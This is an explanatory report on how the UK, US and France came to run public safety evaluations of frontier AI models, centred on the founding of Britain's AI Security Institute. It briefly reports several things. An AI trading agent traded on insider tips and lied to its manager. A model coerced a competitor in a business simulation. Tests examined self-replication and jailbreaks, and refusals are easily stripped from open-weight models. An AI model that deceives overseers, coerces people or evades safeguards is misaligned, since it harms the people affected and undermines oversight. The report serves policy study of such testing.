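# Government safety evaluation of large foundation models in national AI strategies: the United Kingdom, the United States and France

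## What is a foundation model, and what does a government test when it evaluates one?

In a government safety evaluation, a public body tests a foundation model, the kind of large AI model behind products such as ChatGPT. Private companies build most of these models. Since 2023 the United Kingdom, the United States and France have each set up a public body to study them for dangers to security and public safety, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. This work is part of a wider national AI plan in all three countries.

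*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Stanford University, coined the term "foundation model" for any model trained on very broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The researchers chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished. Other people build on it, and its flaws carry over into whatever they build.

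### How developers make a foundation model

Developers begin by collecting a vast amount of text, and often images and audio, much of it from the internet. They then train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, to predict missing pieces of that data. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of filling the gap in "I like ___ sprouts". When a prediction is wrong, the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next one. Nobody has to label the data, because the hidden word is itself the answer, so the method works on almost unlimited data. The developer ends up owning the adjusted numbers, which are called the model's weights or parameters.

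This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. In the next stage, post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, and rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, until it behaves like a useful assistant. Finally, the developer builds a product around the model. GPT-5, from the US company OpenAI, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Testers have to know whether they are testing the model or the system, because a filter in the system may block an answer that the model alone would give.

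One model can serve thousands of uses because adapting it costs far less than making it. A customer can describe a task in ordinary language, train the model further on the firm's own documents, or connect it to a browser and other tools so that it works as an agent, a program that carries out a job in many steps with little supervision. A hospital and a bank may be running the same weights, and any flaw in those weights then appears in both places. This makes it efficient for a government to examine the model itself. But as Bommasani and colleagues recognized early, it is much easier to reason about a particular system with particular users than about a model that could be used anywhere.

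The other difficulty is that the developer does not know in advance everything the model can do. Developers train a foundation model to make predictions rather than designing it from a list of functions, and its abilities are by-products of that training. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, and users found that they could give it a new task just by describing the task in words. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody had trained it to do this or expected that it could.

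A more recent case worried governments much more. The US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the model proved so good at breaking into computer systems that the company withheld it from the public. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this, and Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* attributes the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Since a model can gain abilities it wasn't specifically trained for, and nobody can simply read them off its weights, people find out what it can do by trying it. Bengio and colleagues describe the methods for explaining what goes on inside a model as still unreliable.

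### Frontier models, training compute, open weights and safeguards

A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The models that qualify change as capabilities improve, so the term is awkward to use in law. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute instead, meaning the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model.

SB 53, a California law on the most advanced models, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. A chip that sustained 10^15 (a million billion) operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 of them; 20,000 such chips together would take about two months. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, above which it presumes that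 a model poses "systemic risk".

Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do, but it is a rough proxy for capability and is becoming rougher. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice expected the strictest duties to fall on about 5 to 15 companies. Their statement, published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cites estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. Developers have also learned to get more out of a model by letting it work longer on each answer, and Bengio and colleagues note that this extra work doesn't count as training. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, treated compute as one factor among others when choosing which models to test.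 It also considered how widely available the models would be.

That last consideration matters because some developers publish their models' weights. Anybody can download, run and alter these open-weight models. Small firms and researchers gain a lot from this, since they could never afford to train such models themselves, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are published.

Publishing a model's weights also undoes most of the safeguards meant to stop it from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they add outside protections, such as a second model that monitors the conversation and blocks dangerous answers before the user sees them, or a team that bans abusive accounts. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which sums up two years of tests to late 2025, basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusals from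 an open-weight model, and whoever runs the model can switch off the monitor. The report also put the best open models only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that testers find in a company's safeguarded model today will probably be available without safeguards in under a year.

### Capability, safeguards and propensity

An evaluation is a structured test of a model, and it can measure three things that people often run together.

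Capability is what a model can do at its best, such as finding a flaw in software and using it to break in. Testers often check this by hiding a short string of text, called a "flag", inside a computer system and telling the model to retrieve it. The correct string shows that the model got in. Testers can grade such tasks by how much experience a human would need, and chain them into an attack on a whole simulated network. When the AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, whereas two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks.

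A test of safeguards measures how hard it is to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The testers pose as attackers and look for a jailbreak, a way of wording or disguising requests that gets past the defences. The AI Security Institute compared two systems released six months apart by asking both for forbidden help with biology. Testers got past the older system's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a technique that anyone could have found on the internet. With the newer system, they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. Since both systems eventually failed, a pass or fail mark would not have shown this difference, so the useful result is the effort required.

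Propensity is what a model tends to do when nobody is steering it towards the behaviour in question. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses an ordinary example to separate propensities from capabilities, the tendency to make things up. The examples that worry governments involve aims or methods that nobody asked for. For the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the research group Apollo Research set up a language model as a trading agent for a fictional company. The researchers told the agent that insider trading is illegal. One simulated colleague warned it that the company might go bankrupt, and another gave it a tip about a coming merger. According to the AI Safety Institute, the agent bought the stock 70% of the time and frequently lied when its manager asked about inside information. In a test of Mythos Preview at Anthropic, described in Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's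 Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026), the model played a business operator. It turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and then threatened to cut off supply to control prices.

Such episodes support few conclusions on their own. The institute called the trading case a demonstration of a single example, and drew no conclusion about how often a model would do this in real use. A simulated office is also an unusual setting, and small changes to the script might change the 70% figure considerably. The demonstration does show that a model can know a rule and still break it, which a test of knowledge would have missed.

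Confusing capability, propensity and safeguards leads to bad inferences. A model's refusal to write attack code is evidence about its safeguards, but it is no evidence that the model couldn't write the code. General ability is also a poor guide to how well a model resists attack. In data from a public attack competition, the AI Security Institute found that ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A model can also have a capability without showing a tendency to use it, so a government needs evidence on both. On the institute's tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, the best success rate rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025, yet by the end of 2025 the institute had no evidence of a model trying to do so unprompted.

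### Evaluation, audit, certification and regulation

Suppose a company promises that its model will not help anyone make a nerve agent. In an evaluation, testers try to get that help from the model. An audit checks conformity, in this case whether the company ran the tests its own policy requires and acted on the results. Certification would produce a formal statement that the model meets some standard, which buyers could rely on. Regulation is the law that makes any of this compulsory and sets a penalty for noncompliance.

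The British institute has avoided certifying models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute's evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe", that it would take no responsibility for release decisions, and that it was not a regulator. A few months later, the AI Safety Institute described its role as "a secondary check". This caution is justified because a test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but failing to find the ability may only mean that the testers did not look hard enough.

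Some regulators have built evaluation into the law. The EU's AI Act places duties on the companies behind the most advanced models, and the European Commission offers the code of practice as a way for them to show that they comply. A company that signs must carry out a full risk assessment, including model evaluations, before it puts a model on the market. California's SB 53 requires less. It takes what the California Assembly calls "a very light-touch approach", under which the largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a transparency report for each model they release. In both cases the company assesses its own model, rather than a government laboratory doing so.

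The timing of a test also matters. Pre-deployment testing happens before the developer releases the model, when a bad result can still lead to stronger safeguards, a delay or a release to fewer customers. California's law allows for this by excluding from its definition of "deploy" cases where a developer provides a model mainly for evaluation. Testing after release can draw on how people actually use the model. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. A model's abilities can also grow after release, as outsiders build better tools around it. The AI Security Institute estimates that in late 2024 the best such tools raised success on a standard set of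 programming problems by almost 40% compared with the same models using only basic tools.

The line between testing before and after release is not sharp, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before letting its own staff use the model widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour was found only after that review, during monitored internal use.

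### Where testing fits in a national AI strategy

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for artificial intelligence, and above all for what it will fund. This usually includes research, training skilled people, computing power, and help for firms and public services to adopt the technology. Governments adopt these strategies for economic reasons, and they also worry somewhat about depending on foreign suppliers.

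In the spring of 2023, UK ministers promised an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce that would build "sovereign" national capabilities and spread the technology through the economy. This was in addition to about £900 million for a supercomputer and a computing facility for researchers. The government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, mentions safety largely as a way to give the public and businesses the confidence to adopt AI.

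Testing other people's products is an unusual part of a national AI strategy because it builds no industry and trains few people. For Britain and France, most of the products are also foreign. Bengio and colleagues cite a count in which about 64% of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States and 24% from China. Governments also examine medicines and aircraft, but the law requires the makers to submit those. The UK government justified testing AI models by arguing that only a state could fill a gap in existing evaluations. Most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that sold them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also required very sensitive knowledge, so the government thought only governments could run them.

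Outsiders could not build a comparable model themselves, because it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a government that wanted to test a frontier model had to ask its developer for access. In June 2023 the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* recorded the first such commitment. AI companies had agreed to give the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes, although no British law required them to.

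## Why did governments turn to the safety of foundation models in 2023?

Britain, the United States and France all had national AI strategies years before any of them had a public body that tested foundation models. They wrote these strategies to strengthen research and industry. The British and American strategies left possible harms mostly to existing regulators, technical standards and private auditors.

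### What the earlier strategies were for

In February 2019 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It told federal agencies to fund research, open government data and computers to researchers, train workers, and protect American technology from foreign rivals. Agencies were also to "reduce barriers to the safe testing and deployment" of AI so that new industries could form. The standards agency NIST had 180 days to plan federal work on technical standards for reliable and trustworthy systems. The order defined "artificial intelligence" as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", an unusual definition that fits its focus on spending.

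By October 2022, the White House under President Joe Biden was paying more attention to harm from AI. Its non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights called for testing before deployment. The blueprint covered automated systems that affect people's rights and opportunities, for example in hiring or lending, but did not address general-purpose models as such.

The French strategy began in 2018 and was mainly a research programme. The Ministry of Higher Education and Research advertised €1.5 billion of public money for it, but *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the state auditor, the Cour des comptes, found that the government had committed less than €1.3 billion. Of this, 46% was for research, including new institutes, university chairs and a supercomputer near Paris, and more than a quarter was for defence and security. Ministers had also planned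 to spend €128 million on university courses below the doctorate, but committed none of it.

The French government announced a second phase of its AI strategy in November 2021, to spread AI through the economy. It then had to move money to generative AI (models that produce text or images) because, according to the Cour des comptes, it had not anticipated the subject before ChatGPT. At the start of 2023, only one French organisation was working on such models.

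The UK government came closest to the later concern with safety. Its *National AI Strategy* (2021) set out a ten-year plan to make the country "a global AI superpower", and most of the planned actions concerned skills, data, computing power, investment and adoption. But the government also wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a machine with very broad abilities whose aims don't match what people want. It promised to monitor progress in AI more closely, assess long-term risks across government, and work with defence officials and researchers on preventing catastrophes.

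In 2021 the British government already accepted that advanced AI might be dangerous, but none of the actions listed in its AI strategy was a programme to test general models itself. For checks on AI products, ministers looked to a private market in "assurance", with audits and certificates like those that accountants sell. They expected this market to become a significant industry in which Britain could excel.

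### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January, two months later, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). That may be too high, because UBS relied on Similarweb's estimates of web traffic. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) trusted a different press report more, which gave a figure of over 30 million users and came from two people who knew the numbers. Either way, ministers and voters could now try a foundation model themselves, which few people outside the industry had done with GPT-3.

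OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared it with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on exams written for people. On a simulated bar exam for American lawyers, GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10% of candidates and GPT-4 around the top 10%. On the law school admission test, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 40th percentile and GPT-4 at about the 88th. OpenAI checked whether exam questions had appeared in the training data, ran each exam again without those questions, and reported the lower of the two scores. But GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on an English literature exam, and both models ranked below the 5th percentile in competitive programming.

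The company could predict part of this progress. Before GPT-4 had finished training, its researchers fitted a simple curve to much smaller models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute and L is the model's average error when it predicts the next piece of text. The exponent b is negative, so the error falls towards c as compute grows. The researchers estimated a, b and c from the small models, which were trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the resulting curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. But average error can't be used to predict which particular tasks a model will be able to do. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

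The *GPT-4 System Card* reports that OpenAI also had more than 50 outside experts look for ways to make the model cause harm before its release. Their fields ranged from chemistry and nuclear risk to fairness and law. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. The model was not vastly better than earlier ones at cybersecurity, although it could make some steps of an attack cheaper. Without its safeguards, it gave more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities.

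OpenAI described the exercise as useful but not comprehensive. It had chosen the testers itself, and noted that they tended to have ties to English-speaking, Western countries. It also thought its way of choosing testers probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. These sensible warnings also show how much of the public evidence about GPT-4 depended on choices made by the company selling it.

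### The warnings of spring 2023

Two weeks after the release of GPT-4, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with extreme risks from technology, drew worldwide attention. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported the first signatures. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, also signed. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), published by Mila, the Quebec institute he founded, quotes the letter's complaint of an "out-of-control race" between laboratories. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause, but no government did.

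On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group in San Francisco, published the second warning, a single sentence saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other risks on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the group explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it had kept the statement short to open up discussion.

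The statement's brevity helped attract a wide range of signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. It also lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as professors from Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign. Signatories could still disagree about how likely extinction was, what would cause it and what to do about it, so the statement is better evidence of how many experts were worried than of the risk itself.

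Governments began to act together in the same month. The G7 is a group of seven large industrial democracies that includes all three countries. At their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, its leaders set up ministerial talks on generative AI, known as the Hiroshima AI Process. On 30 October they endorsed the resulting guiding principles and voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. Under the code, developers should look for risks before and after release, using both their own tests and independent ones. The G7 left developers to arrange this testing.

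The United States obtained voluntary commitments from leading companies in July. Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on the same day the G7 endorsed its code.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley

On 1 and 2 November 2023, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park. The UK government (2023) presented the resulting declaration as a world first and stressed that both the United States and China had taken part. France, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia also signed.

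*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, begins with the benefits of AI and with concerns such as fairness, privacy and bias. It then singles out frontier models, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm. The signatories worried about deliberate misuse and about losing control of such models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

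The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop national policies in response. The policies were to include tools for safety testing and more expertise within government. The signatories also expected companies to be more open about their models. They agreed to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024.

These commitments were weak. The signatories set no limit on any model, created no inspectorate and promised no money. They noted twice that countries might act according to their own "national circumstances". This loose wording probably helped to get both China and the United States to sign. Still, the signatories had recognised public testing as a proper job for governments, and none of the three earlier national strategies had planned such testing for general models.

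On the summit's second day, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, and several governments and companies agreed to work together on safety testing. Ministers told the UK Parliament that Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report, which began the series that became the *International AI Safety Report*. South Korea and France would host the next summits, according to SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023).

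### Why 2023?

The most obvious explanation is a jump in capability, which fits the dates fairly well, since the taskforce, the G7 talks and the summit all came within eight months of GPT-4. But the public excitement had begun earlier, when ChatGPT still ran on GPT-3.5, which suggests that wide use mattered as well as raw ability. Tests of GPT-4 had also found little that looked catastrophic. Governments were more plausibly alarmed by how much models improved from one to the next and how hard it was to predict what the next one would do. The Bletchley signatories gave this reason when they wrote that frontier capabilities were "not fully understood" and so hard to predict.

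Researchers' warnings did less to change policy at first. In late April, about four weeks after the pause letter made headlines, Britain announced its Foundation Model Taskforce. It was still mainly an industrial project, meant to boost what *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (The Next Web, 2023) called the country's "sovereignty and competitiveness".

The tone changed over the next few weeks. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. On 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement, he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Planning probably began before the statement came out, so the statement is unlikely to have been the only cause, but the same people were also warning ministers in private.

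In 2021 the UK government had already written that concern about AI safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". By 2023 the heads of the leading companies were also giving warnings, and millions of people had used the technology. These changes help to explain why governments took up extreme risks, but not why they chose to test models. The pause letter asked governments to stop development if companies would not, and the extinction statement asked for nothing specific.

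Governments' choice of testing makes more sense given how little they knew about the models. OpenAI had published the number of parameters in GPT-3, but for GPT-4 it withheld the model's size, training compute, hardware and dataset construction, citing both competition and safety. It had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release and seven months before GPT-4's. Until GPT-4 was released, outsiders depended on OpenAI for access to the model or information about what it could do.

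Jack Clark made the fullest argument from this problem in a July 2023 essay on the new British taskforce, *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies the taskforce would be testing, and he noted that the essay might not match his employer's views.

Clark argued that a government that cannot run AI models itself has to take companies' claims about them on trust, or rely on advice from people in the same industry. Any rules it wrote would then rest on what the companies had chosen to tell it, which he thought would end in "a quiet and dull transfer of power" to private firms. He proposed that the state employ its own engineers, who could put any question to any important model. They could check what companies said, examine models already in wide circulation, and look for dangerous abilities before a release. Clark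 thought ordinary online access would be enough for about 90% of this work, and he sketched a team of 15 to 20 people.

Clark acknowledged that the tests were not ready. Policymakers often told him they assumed that reliable tests for fairness or biological risk already existed, and he had to explain that testing was less advanced than they thought. He saw this as another reason for governments to start, since they would at least learn how hard evaluations were by trying to run them.

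Clark had an interest in the outcome, since a company like Anthropic gains credibility when a government examines its models and may prefer testing to stricter rules. But he was also arguing for public officials to have more leverage over companies like his own, and he warned them that industry would lobby the taskforce. His main point doesn't depend on trusting him. OpenAI's silence about GPT-4 had shown that governments couldn't inspect models themselves and had to rely on the developers. Even with its own engineers, a state would still depend on the companies for access to their models.

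British ministers gave similar reasons when they launched the institute in November. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes its mission as preventing "surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances. The institute would also ensure that developers were not "marking their own homework" on safety.

The same press release says that the institute would "cement the UK's position as a world leader in AI safety". British officials repeatedly expressed this kind of ambition. In April, when the IMF was forecasting that the UK economy would shrink that year, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan wanted to keep Britain "at the front of the pack". Clark also saw a diplomatic opportunity, since Britain had a strong AI industry and was a natural bridge between the United States and the European Union. Although Britain had few frontier developers, it could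 still become the place where others came to discuss and test their models.

Competition helps to explain who moved first and how each country responded. It can't by itself explain why they acted in 2023, because all three governments had wanted to lead in AI for years. France was no less ambitious than the other two, but the first response its auditors describe was to fund French generative AI.

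The public record suggests that ChatGPT and GPT-4 made the subject urgent, and that the warnings put extreme risks on the agenda. Governments' dependence on developers best explains why they responded with testing, and national ambition best explains why Britain did so first. These conclusions rest on public documents, in which ministers gave the reasons they were willing to publish. Their private papers might change this account, most likely by showing that industry and diplomacy mattered more.

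### Extreme risks and present harms

Many researchers thought governments were worrying about the wrong things. After the extinction statement, TechTarget reported the view that society should deal with the existing problem of AI bias instead. In March, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues had made a similar objection to the pause letter, which cited their well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. They argued that the letter focused on hypothetical future dangers and left out harms companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media.

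This objection is partly about resources, since ministers have limited time and a government can hire only so many engineers who understand these models. If those engineers work on machines that might escape human control, fewer people are left to check whether a program discriminates against job applicants. The objection is also political, because critics worry that talk of extinction makes companies look like the guardians of a powerful technology and draws attention away from what they are doing now.

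The tests of GPT-4 gave the critics some support, because they produced stronger evidence of bias than of self-copying. OpenAI found that the model could reproduce demeaning stereotypes about marginalised groups, while testers found that it probably could not yet copy itself.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that governments should deal with both. In its press release, the center said it was crucial to address the harms people were already feeling. Hendrycks compared AI to pandemics, which most people had not thought about before COVID-19, and argued that institutions have to be in place before a disaster. If he is right, governments should not wait for a model to cause a catastrophe before they start testing.

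Clark instead based his answer on a division of labour. He called the study of AI's effects on society "incredibly important" but ranked it below tests for misuse and for models with the wrong aims. He argued that universities, think tanks and some companies were already studying bias, where the taskforce had no special advantage, and that a government's advantage was in tests that needed classified information.

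Hendrycks's reply is a good answer to the claim that nobody can care about two problems at once, but a weaker answer to the worry about resources. A team of 20 has to put some work first, and Clark's own ranking shows what that work was likely to be. His division of labour is reasonable, but it protects people from discrimination only if the other organisations have enough money and access to the models to do their part. The two kinds of work overlap, since engineers who can run a model for a biology test can also run it for a bias test.

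The UK government launched the institute to explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of human control, which the government called the most unlikely but extreme risk. The institute's staff then had to decide how many of these risks they could cover.

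## How did the United Kingdom build a state evaluator?

Britain's AI Safety Institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and was launched as the AI Safety Institute in November. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its stated purpose changed a good deal over those two years, but it is still part of a government department and still has no powers of its own over AI companies.

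### From sovereign capability to safety research

On 24 April 2023, UK ministers announced the taskforce's first £100 million, which the government planned to spend on building and buying AI, through "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement". Ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months, and cited research suggesting that broad adoption could triple the growth rate of national productivity.

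Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan called safety and reliability the greatest capability the country could develop, but mainly as a way to encourage adoption. A programme built on that reasoning would mostly check whether a model gives nurses or teachers correct answers, rather than whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth as chair of the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had co-written an annual survey of AI since 2018. In April he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slowdown in the race towards "God-like AI". The government now described safety research before the autumn summit as a key focus for the coming months. Hogarth put it more bluntly on Twitter, writing that the taskforce had "£100m to spend on AI safety" and asking AI specialists and safety researchers around the world to get in touch.

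Within eight weeks, the chair was describing the same £100 million, originally for infrastructure and procurement, as a safety budget. The official wording changed less. Ministers still talked about seizing "extraordinary opportunities", and they wanted early access to companies' models partly to understand how the models could be useful.

The summit that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced on 7 June most likely caused the change. The taskforce had about five months to give ministers something of their own to say about the risks of frontier models, and a chatbot pilot in a hospital would not have helped. The choice of Hogarth probably mattered too. Researchers who answered his appeal would have expected to work on safety, and the taskforce would have struggled to turn them into a procurement team.

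The September name, which replaced "foundation" with "frontier", confirmed the new direction. When the institute took over in November, the government's founding paper left the parent department with two parts of the April plan, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British industry. Separating these aims from testing was sensible, because a team that has to promote a technology has a reason to test it leniently. The aims received more money of their own in October 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £60 million for a Sovereign AI Fund that invests in British AI companies.

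### People, computers and access to models

Ministers modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. They delegated authority to the chair so that he could decide quickly, and he reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

Speed mattered most in hiring. Hogarth later wrote that when he arrived, the department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI. He reported progress in combined years of research experience, which reached 50 by early September and 150 by the end of October. This measure makes progress look large, since a few senior people can have decades of experience between them. But the taskforce and the institute attracted people whom AI companies also wanted, including Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind.

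The institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, made up of a civil service salary and an allowance for scarce skills. Few British officials earn that much, but the leading AI companies can pay several times more, so the institute still depends on researchers who will take a pay cut. Many people who can test frontier models learned how at the companies that build them, which creates a risk of divided loyalties. The government required Hogarth to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them.

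The researchers also needed computers, and at the launch the UK government promised the institute priority access to new public supercomputers. These included Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, part of a £300 million network that ministers expected to raise Britain's public computing capacity for AI thirtyfold. The institute can use such machines to run open-weight models for as long as it likes, without asking the developer. They are much less useful for closed models such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, because the companies do not release the weights.

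The institute therefore relies on voluntary agreements for closed models. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and senior executives from Meta and Microsoft sent statements for its launch, welcoming the institute and saying they looked forward to working with it. None of them promised in those statements to hold a model back until the institute had finished testing it.

This weakness showed in April 2024, when *Politico* reported that most of the leading developers had not given the institute access to their newest models before release. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had urged the taskforce in a 2023 essay to test models before release, told *Politico* that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI let the institute test new models before release, alongside its American counterpart.

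In autumn 2026 the government still had to negotiate access to the most powerful models. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain" access to these models before release. The talks had run from a royal gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. They succeeded, and Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The government would not have needed weeks of talks if the institute had a legal right to see the models. The talks also involved Washington, so Britain now has to stay on good terms with the American government, as well as with American companies, to see what those companies are about to release.

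### The institute's size in 2026

Narayan put the institute's staff at more than 100 technical specialists in October 2026, at least five times the team of 15 to 20 that Clark had outlined in 2023. The institute had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

In 2025 the institute reported funding of £66 million a year. On 24 October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. Ministers did not say how many years that sum covers, so it cannot be added to the annual figure to give a current budget. Even if the institute spent all £120 million in one year, that would be less than a developer may pay to train a single frontier model.

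The same package included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is separate from the institute, but the government has still accepted a very large gift from companies whose products it examines, and it also depends on their goodwill for access. The AI Security Institute has its own research agreement with Google DeepMind. No public evidence suggests that any of this has made a test less rigorous. But the arrangement would look much better if the companies were legally required to provide access, because the government would then have less to lose by annoying them.

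The institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham merged that department with the business department in July 2026. A directorate is a unit inside a ministry, so ministers can rename it, give it new work or close it without Parliament's approval.

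Burnham's government has kept the AI Security Institute close to the prime minister. It set up an AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, which reports directly to the prime minister and coordinates policy on the opportunities and risks of AI. In September the government made Leung vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Two months later the AI Security Institute (2026) addressed a four-page letter to Burnham, and his office published it the next day. This access is valuable, but it depends on each prime minister wanting to keep it.

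### What the change of name dropped and added

Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers also created a team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office (the interior ministry).

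Most of this list was already part of the institute's work. The emphasis on crime and the explicit exclusion of bias were new. The institute's remit at its launch had included bias, and the UK government had given a way to analyse training data for bias as an example of the tools it might provide.

Kyle's main argument was that a sharper focus would help protect citizens of Britain and its allies from people who wanted to use AI to harm them, though he said the institute's work would not change. The government also argued that the change would help growth, because people would adopt AI more readily if they felt secure. Donelan had made much the same case for safety in April 2023. On the day of the change, the government also signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services.

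Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies how AI affects society, was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly excluded bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He warned that a range of harms to people and society might now go unaddressed, including some that the AI Security Institute had earlier committed to studying. Others suspected that ministers wanted to please the Trump administration, which disliked talk of AI safety. The timing is consistent with that suspicion, since Britain had joined the United States three days earlier in declining to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, but ministers denied that this was their motive for the Paris decision.

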